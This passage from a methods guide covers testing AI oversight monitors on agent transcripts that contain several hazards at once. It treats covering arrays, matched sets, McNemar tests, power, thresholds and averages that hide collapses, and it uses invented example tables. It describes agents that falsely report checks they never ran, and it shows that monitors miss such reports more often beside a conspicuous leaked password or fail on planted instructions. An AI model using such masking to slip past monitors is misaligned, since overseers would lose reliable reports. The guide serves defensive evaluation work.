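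If the figures disagree, the team should next compare recall on false reports that occur alone, since real examples of these are easier to find. If the monitor catches 90% of the constructed ones but only 70% of the real ones, perhaps because real agents write vaguer things like "this should be working now", then the constructed false reports are too easy, whatever else is in the transcript. But if recall on lone false reports agrees and recall on mixed transcripts doesn't, the problem is in how the hazards were combined. For example, the false report in a real session may be about the deleted folder, while the team inserted two unrelated hazards. It should then build new sets in which one hazard leads to the other.

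Rare combinations of hazards still belong in the test set. In *The AETG System*, Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) faced a similar question about a plan for testing telephone calls, in which two thirds of the calls failed to go through. They accepted that this was nothing like normal use, but argued that many faults appear only in unusual, realistic situations and that tests of such situations should complement tests drawn from normal use.

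### Choosing combinations

Suppose the company now watches for eight hazards, adding weakened tests, unapproved packages, exposed customer data and changed permissions to the original four. Eight hazards give 28 pairs and 56 triples. Building 50 matched sets of six versions for every pair would take 8,400 transcripts, not counting triples.

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program may fail only when two settings have a particular combination of values. They usually use pairwise coverage, choosing tests so that every combination of values for any two settings appears in at least one test. Related designs go back to the 1980s, and Cohen and colleagues described a system that generated such tests automatically. Their example is a telephone switch with four settings, such as the type of call and who pays for it. Each setting has three values, so there are 81 possible tests.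 Starting from a default and changing one setting at a time takes nine tests and covers 30 of the 54 pairs of values, while a better choice of nine tests covers all 54.

The saving grows with the number of settings. For 40 settings with three values each, Cohen and colleagues needed only 21 tests to cover every pair, because the number of tests rises with the logarithm of the number of settings.

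A test set can treat each hazard as a setting with two values, present and absent. Full pairwise coverage then requires four cases for every pair of hazards: both, each without the other, and neither. A single transcript with all eight hazards would contain all 28 pairs, but it would not test whether the monitor catches a false report when there is no password. Six transcripts are enough to cover all four cases for every pair.

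| Transcript | Hazards present |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | password, network, deletion, false report, weakened tests |
| 2 | password, network, package, customer data, permissions |
| 3 | deletion, false report, package, customer data |
| 4 | password, deletion, weakened tests, package, permissions |
| 5 | network, false report, weakened tests, customer data, permissions |
| 6 | none |

Each hazard appears in three of the first five transcripts. Any two hazards appear together in at least one transcript, and each also appears in at least one without the other. Testers call such a list a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several tools that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

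The team has to exclude any impossible combinations, as Cohen and colleagues excluded international calls to toll-free numbers. For example, if "customer data" meant sending records to an outside server without permission, it could never occur without network access, so transcript 3 could not exist as listed, but transcript 2 would be fine.

Running the monitor on the six transcripts is a quick way to find out that something is wrong, but it can't establish which pair of hazards is responsible. Suppose the monitor misses the false report in transcripts 1 and 5 and catches it in transcript 3. Network access and weakened tests both appear in 1 and 5, and neither appears in 3, so either one or the combination could be the cause. The cause could also be the number of hazards, since transcripts 1 and 5 each contain five and transcript 3 contains four.

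*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) explains that a covering array can reveal that some faulty combination exists, but the results generally don't identify which one. Colbourn and McClary designed larger arrays, called locating and detecting arrays, that can identify a limited number of faulty combinations. These work best when a faulty combination fails every time. A monitor that catches a false report in 60% of mixed transcripts and 84% of others fails in both groups, but more often in the mixed one. The team would do better to repeat the six patterns on many base transcripts, then build matched sets for the pairs that look suspicious.

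Cohen and colleagues put only one invalid value in each test so that one couldn't hide another. A program usually stops at the first invalid value, so the tester would never learn how it handled the second. Someone testing a monitor for interference wants more than one hazard in a test, because they are measuring whether one hides another.

Testing pairs of hazards may not be enough. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. In one NASA application, 67% of failures took only one value to trigger, 93% took at most two, and 98% took at most three. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for monitors. A reasonable test set would cover every pair at least lightly and add the triples and larger groups that are common in the logs, such as the four hazards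 in the nightly job.

The team should build most of its matched sets from pairs of hazards that often occur together, or where missing one hazard would cause serious harm. But it needs a minimum number of examples for every hazard. Among the labels in GMP's co-occurrence task, insults appear 575 times and drug abuse 34 times, so any estimate for drug abuse in mixed texts is based on very few examples.

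### Order, position, severity and conspicuousness

The same two hazards can be arranged in many ways. For example, the agent could falsely claim halfway through that it has tested a new library, then print a password in a later step. The team should reverse the order in some of the sets, in case the monitor misses whichever hazard comes last.

The position of the false report needs to be varied separately from its order relative to the password, because the report can come early or late in either order. The simplest way is to place the report near the beginning, middle and end of otherwise similar transcripts, with the password before it in some and after it in others.

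The team should also vary how serious the password is separately from how easy it is to notice. An administrator's password for the customer database may be buried in 400 lines of log output, while a throwaway password for a test machine may be printed alone on a line marked "PASSWORD". If the monitor tends to name only the worst hazard, it will miss the false report more often when the administrator's password is present. If it tends to name only the most obvious hazard, it will miss the false report more often when the throwaway password is present. Tests that use only serious, obvious passwords can't show which tendency the monitor has. The team can judge how easy a password is to notice by how often a different monitor finds it when it is the only hazard.

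Three positions, two orders, two levels of severity and two levels of conspicuousness make 24 arrangements for each pair of hazards. Pairwise coverage helps here too, since six arrangements can cover every combination of any two of these settings. The size of the reduction depends on how the team defines the settings, a point *M³-Test* makes about pictures and questions, each of which can be altered in several ways. If the team treats the placement of the hazards as one setting with six values and the type of password as another with four, covering every pair takes all 24 arrangements. If it splits them into the four smaller settings, six are enough, but those six may leave out particular combinations of three settings, such as an early false report in a transcript with a serious but well-hidden password.

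### Checking the labels

A person needs to confirm that each inserted hazard is present. Asking reviewers to list everything wrong with a transcript is a poor way to do this, because they may be subject to the same effect as the monitor. The radiologists in the added-nodule experiments became reluctant to report other abnormalities, even though they were experts looking for them.

Ideally, each reviewer gets one question about one hazard, such as "Does the agent claim to have run checks that it didn't run?" The reviewer should not know which other hazards the team inserted. Some transcripts should contain no such claim, so that the right answer isn't always yes.

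A reviewer who reads the mixed transcript will still see the password. With matched sets, the reviewer can instead judge the false report in the version with the harmless settings file, while a second reviewer judges the password in the version where the checks really ran. A text comparison can then check whether the mixed version contains both passages word for word. If it does, both labels should hold there, unless one hazard changes the meaning of the other. After the separate checks, someone should look for such changes in a sample of the mixed transcripts. For natural examples, the team can black out one hazard while a reviewer judges the other.

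Reviewers should also mark the lines where each hazard occurs. Two labels on the same lines probably describe one act, as in the smart-lock example with three labels, while labels on different lines describe separate events. Without line numbers, the team might count one act with several labels as a mixed example.

The clean transcripts also need checking for all eight hazards. If a "clean" session already contains an unapproved package, every version built from it will contain a hazard that is missing from its label. Each time the monitor correctly reports the package, the report will look like a false alarm.

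Models can do some of this work, but their agreement on a label doesn't guarantee that the label is complete. GMP used three models to label each text and sent it to human experts only when all three disagreed. If two of the models left out the same second violation, their shorter list became the label and no expert saw it. Mo and colleagues set a stricter rule, that all three models must agree, but all three could still leave out the same hazard, especially if language models tend to give short lists. Asking each model about one hazard at a time would reduce this risk, and so would having people check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. The monitor being tested should not help label the test set.

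### Harm that exists only in the combination

In all the examples so far, each hazard would be harmful on its own. Sometimes the parts are harmful only in combination. Suppose the agent copies a table of salaries listed by staff number into a shared folder, and later copies in a staff directory that gives the name for each number. The salary table contains no names and the directory is open to everyone in the company, but anyone with both can look up a colleague's pay.

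Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models on a physical version of this. In 20 of his 60 invented scenarios, several sensor readings are high but each is below its own safety limit. For the chemical sensors, he used an index from workplace safety rules that adds up the readings as fractions of their limits:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

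Here C is a reading and L is its limit, and a total above 1 is cause for concern. In one scenario, carbon monoxide is at 56 parts per million against a limit of 70, and carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapours are also at about 80% of their limits. The total is 3.23, but no single-sensor alarm would go off.

Iqbal reports that the models typically checked the sensors one by one, found each reading within its limit, and classified the room as safe. When asked what to do, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 on scenarios where one sensor exceeded its limit but only 0.17 where several were high. DeepSeek's score fell less, from 0.76 to 0.59.

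The study is more useful as an example of this kind of harm than as a measure of how often models miss it. Its headline contrast, between near-perfect scores on single sensors and near-zero scores on several, compares answers to different questions. The near-perfect scores are for comparing a reading with its limit. When asked whether precautions were needed, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.24 even when one sensor clearly exceeded its limit, so their scores could not fall much further. Iqbal says that strict marking made these scores too low.

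The automatic scoring may also be faulty. In the multi-sensor scenarios, the correct answer was that every reading was within its limit, yet no model averaged above 0.29 on this comparison. Iqbal found and fixed one scoring error. Gemini kept repeating the question, which contained the words "exceeds its safety threshold", and the scorer counted them as its answer. The fix lowered Gemini's score on these comparisons from 1.00 to 0.00. Since no reading exceeded its limit, it is odd that those words had earned full marks. A team should check its scorer on a few answers it knows are right and a few it knows are wrong.

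The labels are also open to question. The index is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and it isn't obvious that carbon monoxide and fine dust qualify. No workplace safety specialist had checked the scenarios, and Iqbal recommends this check as a next step. Labels for harm that exists only in a combination always depend on a rule for when the combination becomes harmful, so the team has to write that rule down before anyone starts labelling.

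A reviewer can decide whether a transcript contains two separate hazards or a harm that comes from a combination by removing one part and checking whether the rest is still harmful. For example, a transcript with a password and a false report contains two hazards, because the report is still false once the password is removed. If a transcript contains a salary table and a staff directory, the harm comes from the combination, because the table is harmless without the directory.

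A combination of this kind should get its own label, with a list of its parts, and count as one hazard. The parts should get no hazard labels. In a matched set, the versions with only the salary table, only the directory and neither are then all clean, and a flag on any of them is a false alarm. If the team labelled the salary table and the directory as two hazards, a monitor that correctly passed the table by itself would seem to have missed one. Recall on combinations should also be kept separate from recall under mixed load, because a monitor that misses the salary leak has failed to connect two harmless facts rather than overlooked one hazard because of another. Checking each file in a separate pass would make that connection harder to detect.

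The label should also record where the combination becomes harmful. Pramod and colleagues study requests that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces, and mark the stretch of each transcript from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that achieves the goal. The monitors they tested could often distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones but were poor at flagging split requests within that stretch. In the salary example, a flag on the first file would come before there was anything to report.

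Some monitors have instructions that cover both harm within a single medium and harm that arises only when media are combined, but they have no way to report which kind they found. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that handle text, images, audio and video, uses a basic prompt that covers both kinds but allows only one verdict and one category in the answer. The same correct category could therefore result from a harmful image or from a harmless image with a caption that makes it harmful, so the test set's labels would have to distinguish the two cases.

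In a single transcript, an agent may print a password and also connect to a server outside its permitted list. Each is a hazard by itself. If the log containing the password then goes to that server, that is a third, more urgent hazard, and the transcript needs three labels.

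## Reporting recall for each hazard under mixed load

Recall under mixed load is per-hazard recall computed only on inputs that contain at least one other hazard. A single figure can't show which of the other hazards lowers recall. If the company's monitor finds 76% of false reports under mixed load, it may find about three quarters of them whatever else is in the transcript. Or it may find nearly all of those that occur alongside a deleted folder and far fewer of those that occur alongside a leaked password. The company would fix these two problems differently.

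### A table of hazards and companions

The main table should have a row for each hazard and a column for each companion, meaning the other hazard in the same transcript. The table below covers the company's four original hazards, and all its numbers are invented. The team built every version from the same 100 clean transcripts, with inserted steps of equal length. "Alone" means that a harmless step replaces the companion.

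| Hazard to find | Alone | With password | With network access | With deletion | With false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked password | 0.96 | – | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Network access | 0.88 | 0.79 | – | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | – | 0.94 |
| False report | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | – |

Recall drops most for false reports. It falls by 24 points when they occur with a password and by 4 with network access, but rises by 4 with a deletion. Passwords lower recall the most, since recall on each of the other three hazards is lowest when a password is also present.

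The table isn't symmetric, nor should we expect it to be. The 100 transcripts that contain both the password and the false report fill two cells, one for recall of each hazard. The monitor reported the password in 96 of these transcripts and the false report in 60. A monitor that tends to report the more obvious hazard first and then stop would produce this pattern.

The two cells for a pair also set limits on how often the monitor reported both hazards. Since 96 and 60 add up to 156, it must have reported both in at least 56 of the 100 transcripts. If a monitor can name only one category, as YuFeng-XGuard does, the two cells cannot add up to more than 1.00.

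The diagonal is blank because a transcript with two instances of the same hazard, such as two leaked passwords, needs a different score. With this score, a monitor that reports "password" would get full credit even if it noticed only one of the two.

Research on people gives some reason to report recall for a hazard separately for each hazard it occurs with. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people searched simulated luggage for banned items. People missed the second item more often when it differed from the first in colour or kind. Monitors may not behave this way, but if they do, averaging recall across the co-occurring hazards would hide it.

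### Hazards lost and hazards gained

The paired difference is recall with the companion minus recall without it, on the same base transcripts. The team can split it into two counts by comparing each transcript's result before and after the password replaced the harmless step.

| | Found beside password | Missed beside password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found alone | 57 | 27 |
| Missed alone | 3 | 13 |

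Adding the password lost 27 false reports and gained 3, so the paired difference is (3 − 27) / 100, or −24 points.

McNemar's test uses only these two counts. If the password made no difference, a transcript whose result changed would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the 30 changes should split about 15 to 15. The test statistic measures how far the split is from even:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (27 − 3)² / 30 = 19.2

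Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 19.2 or higher less than once in 50,000. The other 70 transcripts don't affect the result, because the monitor got both versions right or both wrong.

Some of the 27 losses may have nothing to do with the password. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice, with identical inputs. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 items, with four losses and three gains. Random changes like these add to both losses and gains and roughly cancel in the difference, so the net loss of 24 is a better estimate of the password's effect than the 27. Running one version twice would show the team how many changes to expect by chance.

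The count should include every mixed transcript, even those in which the monitor missed the password and so may not have been distracted by it. Psychologists often excluded similar cases by counting only the trials in which people found the other target first. But people tend to find the easier target first, so this rule discards many trials in which the target of interest was easy to see. Adamo and colleagues report that four ways of analysing one dataset gave effect sizes from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations, and the largest came from a rule of this kind with no matching.

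When the counts are small, the choice of which version of the test to use can change whether the result is significant. The usual version relies on a large-sample approximation, while the exact version adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the one observed. In a medical example from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), eight patients changed, seven in one direction and one in the other. The usual version gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact version gives 0.070.

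Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039 here. Its error rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they checked. They advise against ever reporting the exact test, which misses too many real differences, or the large-sample test with a "continuity correction". *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses both, switching from the exact test to the corrected one at 25 changes. The mid-p test seems the better default for small cells, but the team should choose a test before it sees the results.

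### How many matched sets are enough

A team planning its test needs to decide how large a fall in recall it wants to detect. For example, it might want to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The test should then detect a real fall of that size in 80% of repeated experiments, and wrongly report a difference in at most 5% of experiments when there is none.

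The number of matched sets depends on the share of hazards lost, l, and the share gained, g:

n = [(1.96 × √(l + g) + 0.84 × √(l + g − (l − g)²)) / (l − g)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The statistics package Stata uses essentially this formula in its *power pairedproportions* command and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. If 12% of the hazards are lost and 2% gained, n is 108, so about 110 sets are enough. Without matching, the team would need about 200 transcripts with the companion and another 200 without it.

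Matching saves test sets to the extent that the monitor treats the two versions similarly. If 10% were lost and none gained, 76 sets would be enough. If the results on the two versions were independent, 18% would be lost and 8% gained, and the team would need about 200 sets, so matching would save nothing. Real comparisons usually fall between these two cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. A paired analysis needed fewer questions every time, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

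Teams whose calculator handles only unmatched groups can multiply its number per group by one minus the correlation between versions. In the planning example the correlation is 0.5, which gives about 100 sets. Kotawala warns that some formulas leave out the variance of one group, so this shortcut gives half the right number, as in an example where it gives 515 instead of 1,028. Teams can check their calculator by entering 0.90 and 0.80 with the planning example's power and level, which should return about 200 per group.

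The sets also have to be independent. If the team makes 110 sets by placing hazards at several points in 20 base transcripts, it has much less evidence than 110 separate transcripts would provide, because a confusing transcript can spoil every set made from it. Kotawala found the same problem in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Among the ten best models, 4 of the 9 gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small for the test to detect reliably, and this rose to 6 after allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject.

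For the four hazards, 110 sets per pair means 660 mixed transcripts, since there are six pairs and each mixed transcript fills two cells.

### Cells that show no clear difference

In the invented table, recall on deletions falls from 0.93 to 0.90 when a password is also present. If the monitor missed five deletions that it had caught without the password, and caught two that it had missed, the drop isn't significant under McNemar's test. The team shouldn't conclude that the password has no effect on recall, because the test could easily have missed a modest one.

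*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, reports the smallest difference each comparison could detect with 80% power. It approximates this as 2.8 × √(share of results that changed / number of items). In one of the audit's comparisons, 35 of 200 answers changed, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. For the deletions, 7 of 100 results changed, and the same formula gives 7.4 points. Smaller differences can still produce a significant result, but the test will miss them more often than it finds them.

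Every cell also needs a 95% confidence interval, because a recall of 0.60 could mean 60 of 100 or 6 of 10. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 0.50 to 0.69 in the first case and from 0.31 to 0.83 in the second. Even for 10 of 10, it extends down to about 0.72.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows why tables with many small cells need careful reading. It compares the recall of an AI judge and human judges on altered audio clips, in 48 cells of at most eight clips each. Seven cells showed a significant difference when the intervals treated the AI and human results as independent, but only two did under an exact McNemar test. In both of those, the human judges had flagged all eight clips and the AI judge none. In three of the other five cells, all the disagreements were in the same direction. But five disagreements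 in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.063, so a cell with only five disagreements can never be significant at the 0.05 level under the exact test. The mid-p value would be 0.031. Some cells in a table of this size will also be significant by chance, so a significant result is a reason to collect more examples of that pair of hazards.

### False alarms caused by a companion

A companion can also lead the monitor to report a hazard that isn't there. The team measures this by taking the versions in which the agent really ran its checks and counting how often the monitor still flags the agent's report as false. These numbers are invented too.

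| Inserted step | Recall on false reports | False alarms about false reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Password | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Network access | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Deletion | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The deletion raised recall by 4 points but false alarms by 13, so it doesn't look helpful overall. A deletion probably makes the monitor more likely to flag anything the agent says afterward, whether or not it is true.

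The password lowered both recall and false alarms, so the monitor's threshold for reporting has risen. In radiology, Adamo and colleagues call this a Type II error. In a Type I error, recall falls but false alarms stay the same. A report that gave only recall would not distinguish the two.

Repeating this measurement for every row gives a second table with the same layout as the first. Each cell holds the rate at which the monitor reports the row's hazard when only the column's hazard is present. McNemar's test also works here, with false alarms that appear and disappear instead of hazards lost and gained.

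### Fixing the thresholds first

The team has to fix a threshold for each hazard before it compares any columns, and it should use the same thresholds throughout the table. It could choose them on a separate batch of transcripts, for example by finding the threshold at which the monitor raises false alarms about each hazard in 5% of clean sessions. A deployed monitor has no information about which column a transcript belongs to, so nobody could run a monitor whose thresholds vary by column. The team can use a rule that lowers one hazard's threshold after the monitor has reported another hazard, provided it writes the rule down first and applies it to every transcript.

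Adjusting thresholds after seeing the results can make them look better without fixing the problem. If the team lowers the threshold for false reports until the password column looks acceptable, part of the improvement will come from fitting these particular 100 transcripts. To guard against a similar problem, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* separates the 28 comparisons fixed in writing before the main runs from 12 exploratory ones.

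After reporting the results at the fixed thresholds, the team can use the monitor's scores to find out why recall changed. For the password transcripts, it lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back at 6%, the rate with the harmless step. If recall then rises from 0.60 to 0.79, about 19 of the 24 points lost came from a shifted threshold and 5 from lost sensitivity. For the deletion, the team raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 6%. If recall is then 0.77, the monitor has become worse at telling true claims from false ones, even though its recall at the fixed threshold went up.

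These splits are rough because a false-alarm rate of 6% rests on six transcripts out of 100, with an interval from about 3% to 12%. The team will need more transcripts without false reports to get a precise answer. If a monitor gives only labels, the share of repeated runs in which it names a hazard can serve as a crude score.

### What exact match can and can't show

Exact match is useful to a reviewer who wants to know how often the monitor's list can be trusted as complete. But it is a poor measure of interference because it falls as the number of judgements rises, even if each judgement is as accurate as before. For example, if ten independent judgements are each right 92.6% of the time, exact match is 0.926¹⁰, or about 46%, the same as OpenAI reported for its larger gpt-oss-safeguard model.

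An exact-match score needs a baseline, which the team gets by multiplying the monitor's accuracies on each hazard for the same transcripts. A score below the baseline suggests that naming one hazard makes the monitor more likely to miss another, while a score above it means that mistakes cluster in certain transcripts.

Llama's misses in the nine-flaw code files clustered in this way, and the three-flaw files of Pushkar and colleagues show the same pattern for all five models. Precision on C files with three flaws was 1.00 throughout, so an exact match means that a model found all three. If misses were independent and every flaw equally hard, the expected share of exact matches would be recall cubed.

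| Model | Recall | All three found, predicted | All three found, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 24% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.60 | 22% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 16% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 15% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.24 | 1% | 7.2% |

Every model found all three flaws more often than predicted. Differences in difficulty between flaws in the same file can't explain this, because they would lower the predicted share. Hard-to-read files or failed insertions could explain it, as they could with nine flaws. The flaws could still interfere with one another, because a large difference between easy and hard files would hide a moderate amount of interference within each file.

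Exact match can also rank models differently than recall does. GPT-4o-mini found slightly fewer flaws than Qwen2.5-72B but gave a complete list more often, presumably because its misses were concentrated in fewer files. Neither measure shows which types of flaw a model misses, so neither can replace the table of hazards and companions.

### A minimal report

The rows below show what a team should publish for one hazard, using the invented results for false reports. The intervals for the change in recall use Newcombe's method for paired proportions. The last column comes from a random sample of the company's logs and shows what share of all false reports occurred with each companion.

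| Companion | Sets | Recall | Lost / gained | Change in points (95% interval) | False alarms | Share in logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, usual length | 100 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.05 | 65% |
| None, harmless step | 100 | 0.84 | – | – | 0.06 | – |
| Password | 100 | 0.60 | 27 / 3 | −24 (−34 to −14) | 0.02 | 15% |
| Network access | 100 | 0.80 | 9 / 5 | −4 (−12 to +4) | 0.06 | 5% |
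| Deletion | 100 | 0.88 | 4 / 8 | +4 (−3 to +12) | 0.19 | 10% |
| Two or more | 100 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.03 | 5% |

The two rows without a companion have different uses. The row with the harmless step is the length control. The row with transcripts of the usual length is the right one for estimating performance in deployment, where a false report that occurs alone has no extra step before it. The last row has no paired difference because transcripts with two companions need their own control, with two harmless steps.

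Weighting each recall figure by its share in the logs gives deployed recall:

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.83

A single-hazard test would have given 0.90, and a plain average of the three cells with one companion gives 0.76. The plain average is too low here because it leaves out the 65% of false reports that occur alone.

The shares in the logs are uncertain too. If 15 of 100 false reports in the sample came with a password, the true share could be between about 9% and 23%. If it were 23%, with fewer false reports occurring alone, deployed recall would be 0.80. The weights for an overall false-alarm rate must instead come from sessions without a false report, because passwords and deletions may be more or less common there.

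Alongside the rows for each hazard, the report should give the monitor's version, its full instruction, its duty count, and each threshold with the date the team fixed it. It should also state where the base transcripts came from, how many separate ones there were, who checked the labels, and which version of McNemar's test the team chose. If the monitor produces scores, the report should add recall at a matched false-alarm rate. If the report includes exact match, it should show the baseline next to it.

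## Finding a collapse on one hazard that the average hides

With eight hazards, the full table of hazards and companions has 56 cells, and many people who decide whether to deploy a monitor will look at one average instead. That average can stay nearly the same even when the monitor stops finding one hazard in most mixed inputs.

Suppose the company's monitor has a recall of 0.95 on each of its eight hazards when that hazard occurs alone. On mixed inputs, recall on false reports falls to 0.40, while recall on the other seven stays at 0.95. False reports make up 2% of all hazard labels, and 35% of false reports occur with another hazard.

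| Measure | Without the collapse | With it | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False reports, mixed inputs | 0.95 | 0.40 | 55 |
| False reports, all inputs | 0.95 | 0.76 | 19 |
| Macro recall, mixed inputs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| Macro recall, all inputs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| Micro recall, mixed inputs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Micro recall, all inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 |

Macro recall on mixed inputs is (7 × 0.95 + 0.40) / 8, or 0.88. A fall of seven points on every hazard would give the same figure, though it would be a much milder problem. Micro recall hides more, because its fall is the product of three numbers:

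share of labels × share that is mixed × fall in recall = 0.02 × 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.00385

A test with 10,000 labelled hazards has a 95% margin of error of about 0.43 points either way, so this fall of 0.4 points could be mistaken for noise. If a new version of the monitor also had 0.4 points higher recall on the other seven hazards, micro recall would not change.

The average recall for a single hazard can also hide a collapse. If recall on false reports is 0.40 when they occur with a password and 0.95 when they occur with each of the other six hazards, the plain average is 0.87.

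### Collapses in published results

In the misuse benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026, one monitor did well on one hazard and scored close to guessing on another. The monitor, built on Google's Gemma 4, reads the whole conversation at each step and rates how malicious the tasks look when taken together. On harmful requests that a user had split into harmless-looking pieces, its AUC (the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.960. On transcripts in which someone had planted an instruction in material that the agent reads, its AUC was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.541.

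The plain average of the two figures is 0.74, which is low enough that someone might question it. But if planted instructions made up only 2% of a test, the weighted average would be 0.95, and the failure would be easy to miss. The result shows how completely a monitor can fail on one threat while doing well on another. It isn't evidence that the hazards interfere with each other, because the two threats were in separate transcripts.

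The monitor failed because it reacted to the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. Every transcript for this threat contains such an instruction, and in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. No threshold helped, since even the strictest one that flagged anything flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. If the harmless transcripts had contained no planted instructions, the monitor would probably have looked excellent. Its recall alone would probably have looked fine too, so a search for collapses has to check false alarms as well.

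The collapse also occurred in models other than Gemma. Across nine models given the same instructions, AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the split requests and between 0.50 and 0.71 on the planted instructions. AUC fell less for two guard models, from 0.91 to 0.80 for Llama Guard 4 and from 0.90 to 0.63 for Qwen3Guard.

A smaller collapse appears in the comparison of 14 guard models by Harsh and colleagues. DynaGuard and DuoGuard have similar average recall over eight categories (macro recall of 0.70 and 0.68). On threats, however, DynaGuard flagged 57% of the samples and DuoGuard only 24%, although DuoGuard flagged at least 64% in every other category. A company worried about threats would be wrong to treat the two as equivalent.

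### Subgroups hidden inside a class

Medical researchers use the term "hidden stratification" for a similar problem, in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups and a model does much worse on some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with one and 0.77 for patients without.

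About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the overall score, even though the untreated patients were the ones in danger. The drain is roughly like a hazard's companion, in that it appears in the same input and affects the model's performance. A monitor could likewise learn to find false reports by looking for a deleted folder, and then do worst on false reports that occur without one.

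Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. A team can list them in advance and label them all, look for patterns in the model's errors, or have an algorithm cluster the examples and then compare error rates across clusters. Simple clustering partly separated out the cases with chest drains, which made up 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster. It barely separated the subgroups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

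The table of hazards and companions lists subgroups in advance, so it can't reveal those that nobody thought to list, such as false reports in vague wording. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that in hospitals, the failures doctors care about don't always match the patient data that developers have. Reading or clustering the misses is therefore still worthwhile after the table is complete.

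Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried clustering on a larger scale. Their model detected 47% of the enlarged hearts in a test set of 22,281 chest X-rays. Recall ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across 15 clusters.

Part of that wider range probably comes from using the model's own predictions in the clustering. The cluster with a recall of 0.98 consisted largely of images that the model had called positive, so its recall was bound to be high. The model correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy hearts in that cluster, which was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest. A team that clusters transcripts to look for weak spots should leave the monitor's answers out of the clustering, or the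 groups it finds will differ mainly because of how they were formed.

When the subgroups are known, the usual summary is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the measure popular in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained one model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. It was right on 94.8% of all test photographs but only 41.1% of those in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and sex. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.

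Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. At first, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs stayed at 41.1%, because models trained either way fitted the training examples almost perfectly and failed only on new ones. When they added a strong penalty to prevent such a close fit, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and average accuracy fell to 93.5%. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the model that failed on most of the worst group.

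*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares ways of retraining a network's final layer on four benchmarks, including one of online comments. Average accuracy stayed almost constant across settings where worst-group accuracy varied substantially.

### Limits for each hazard

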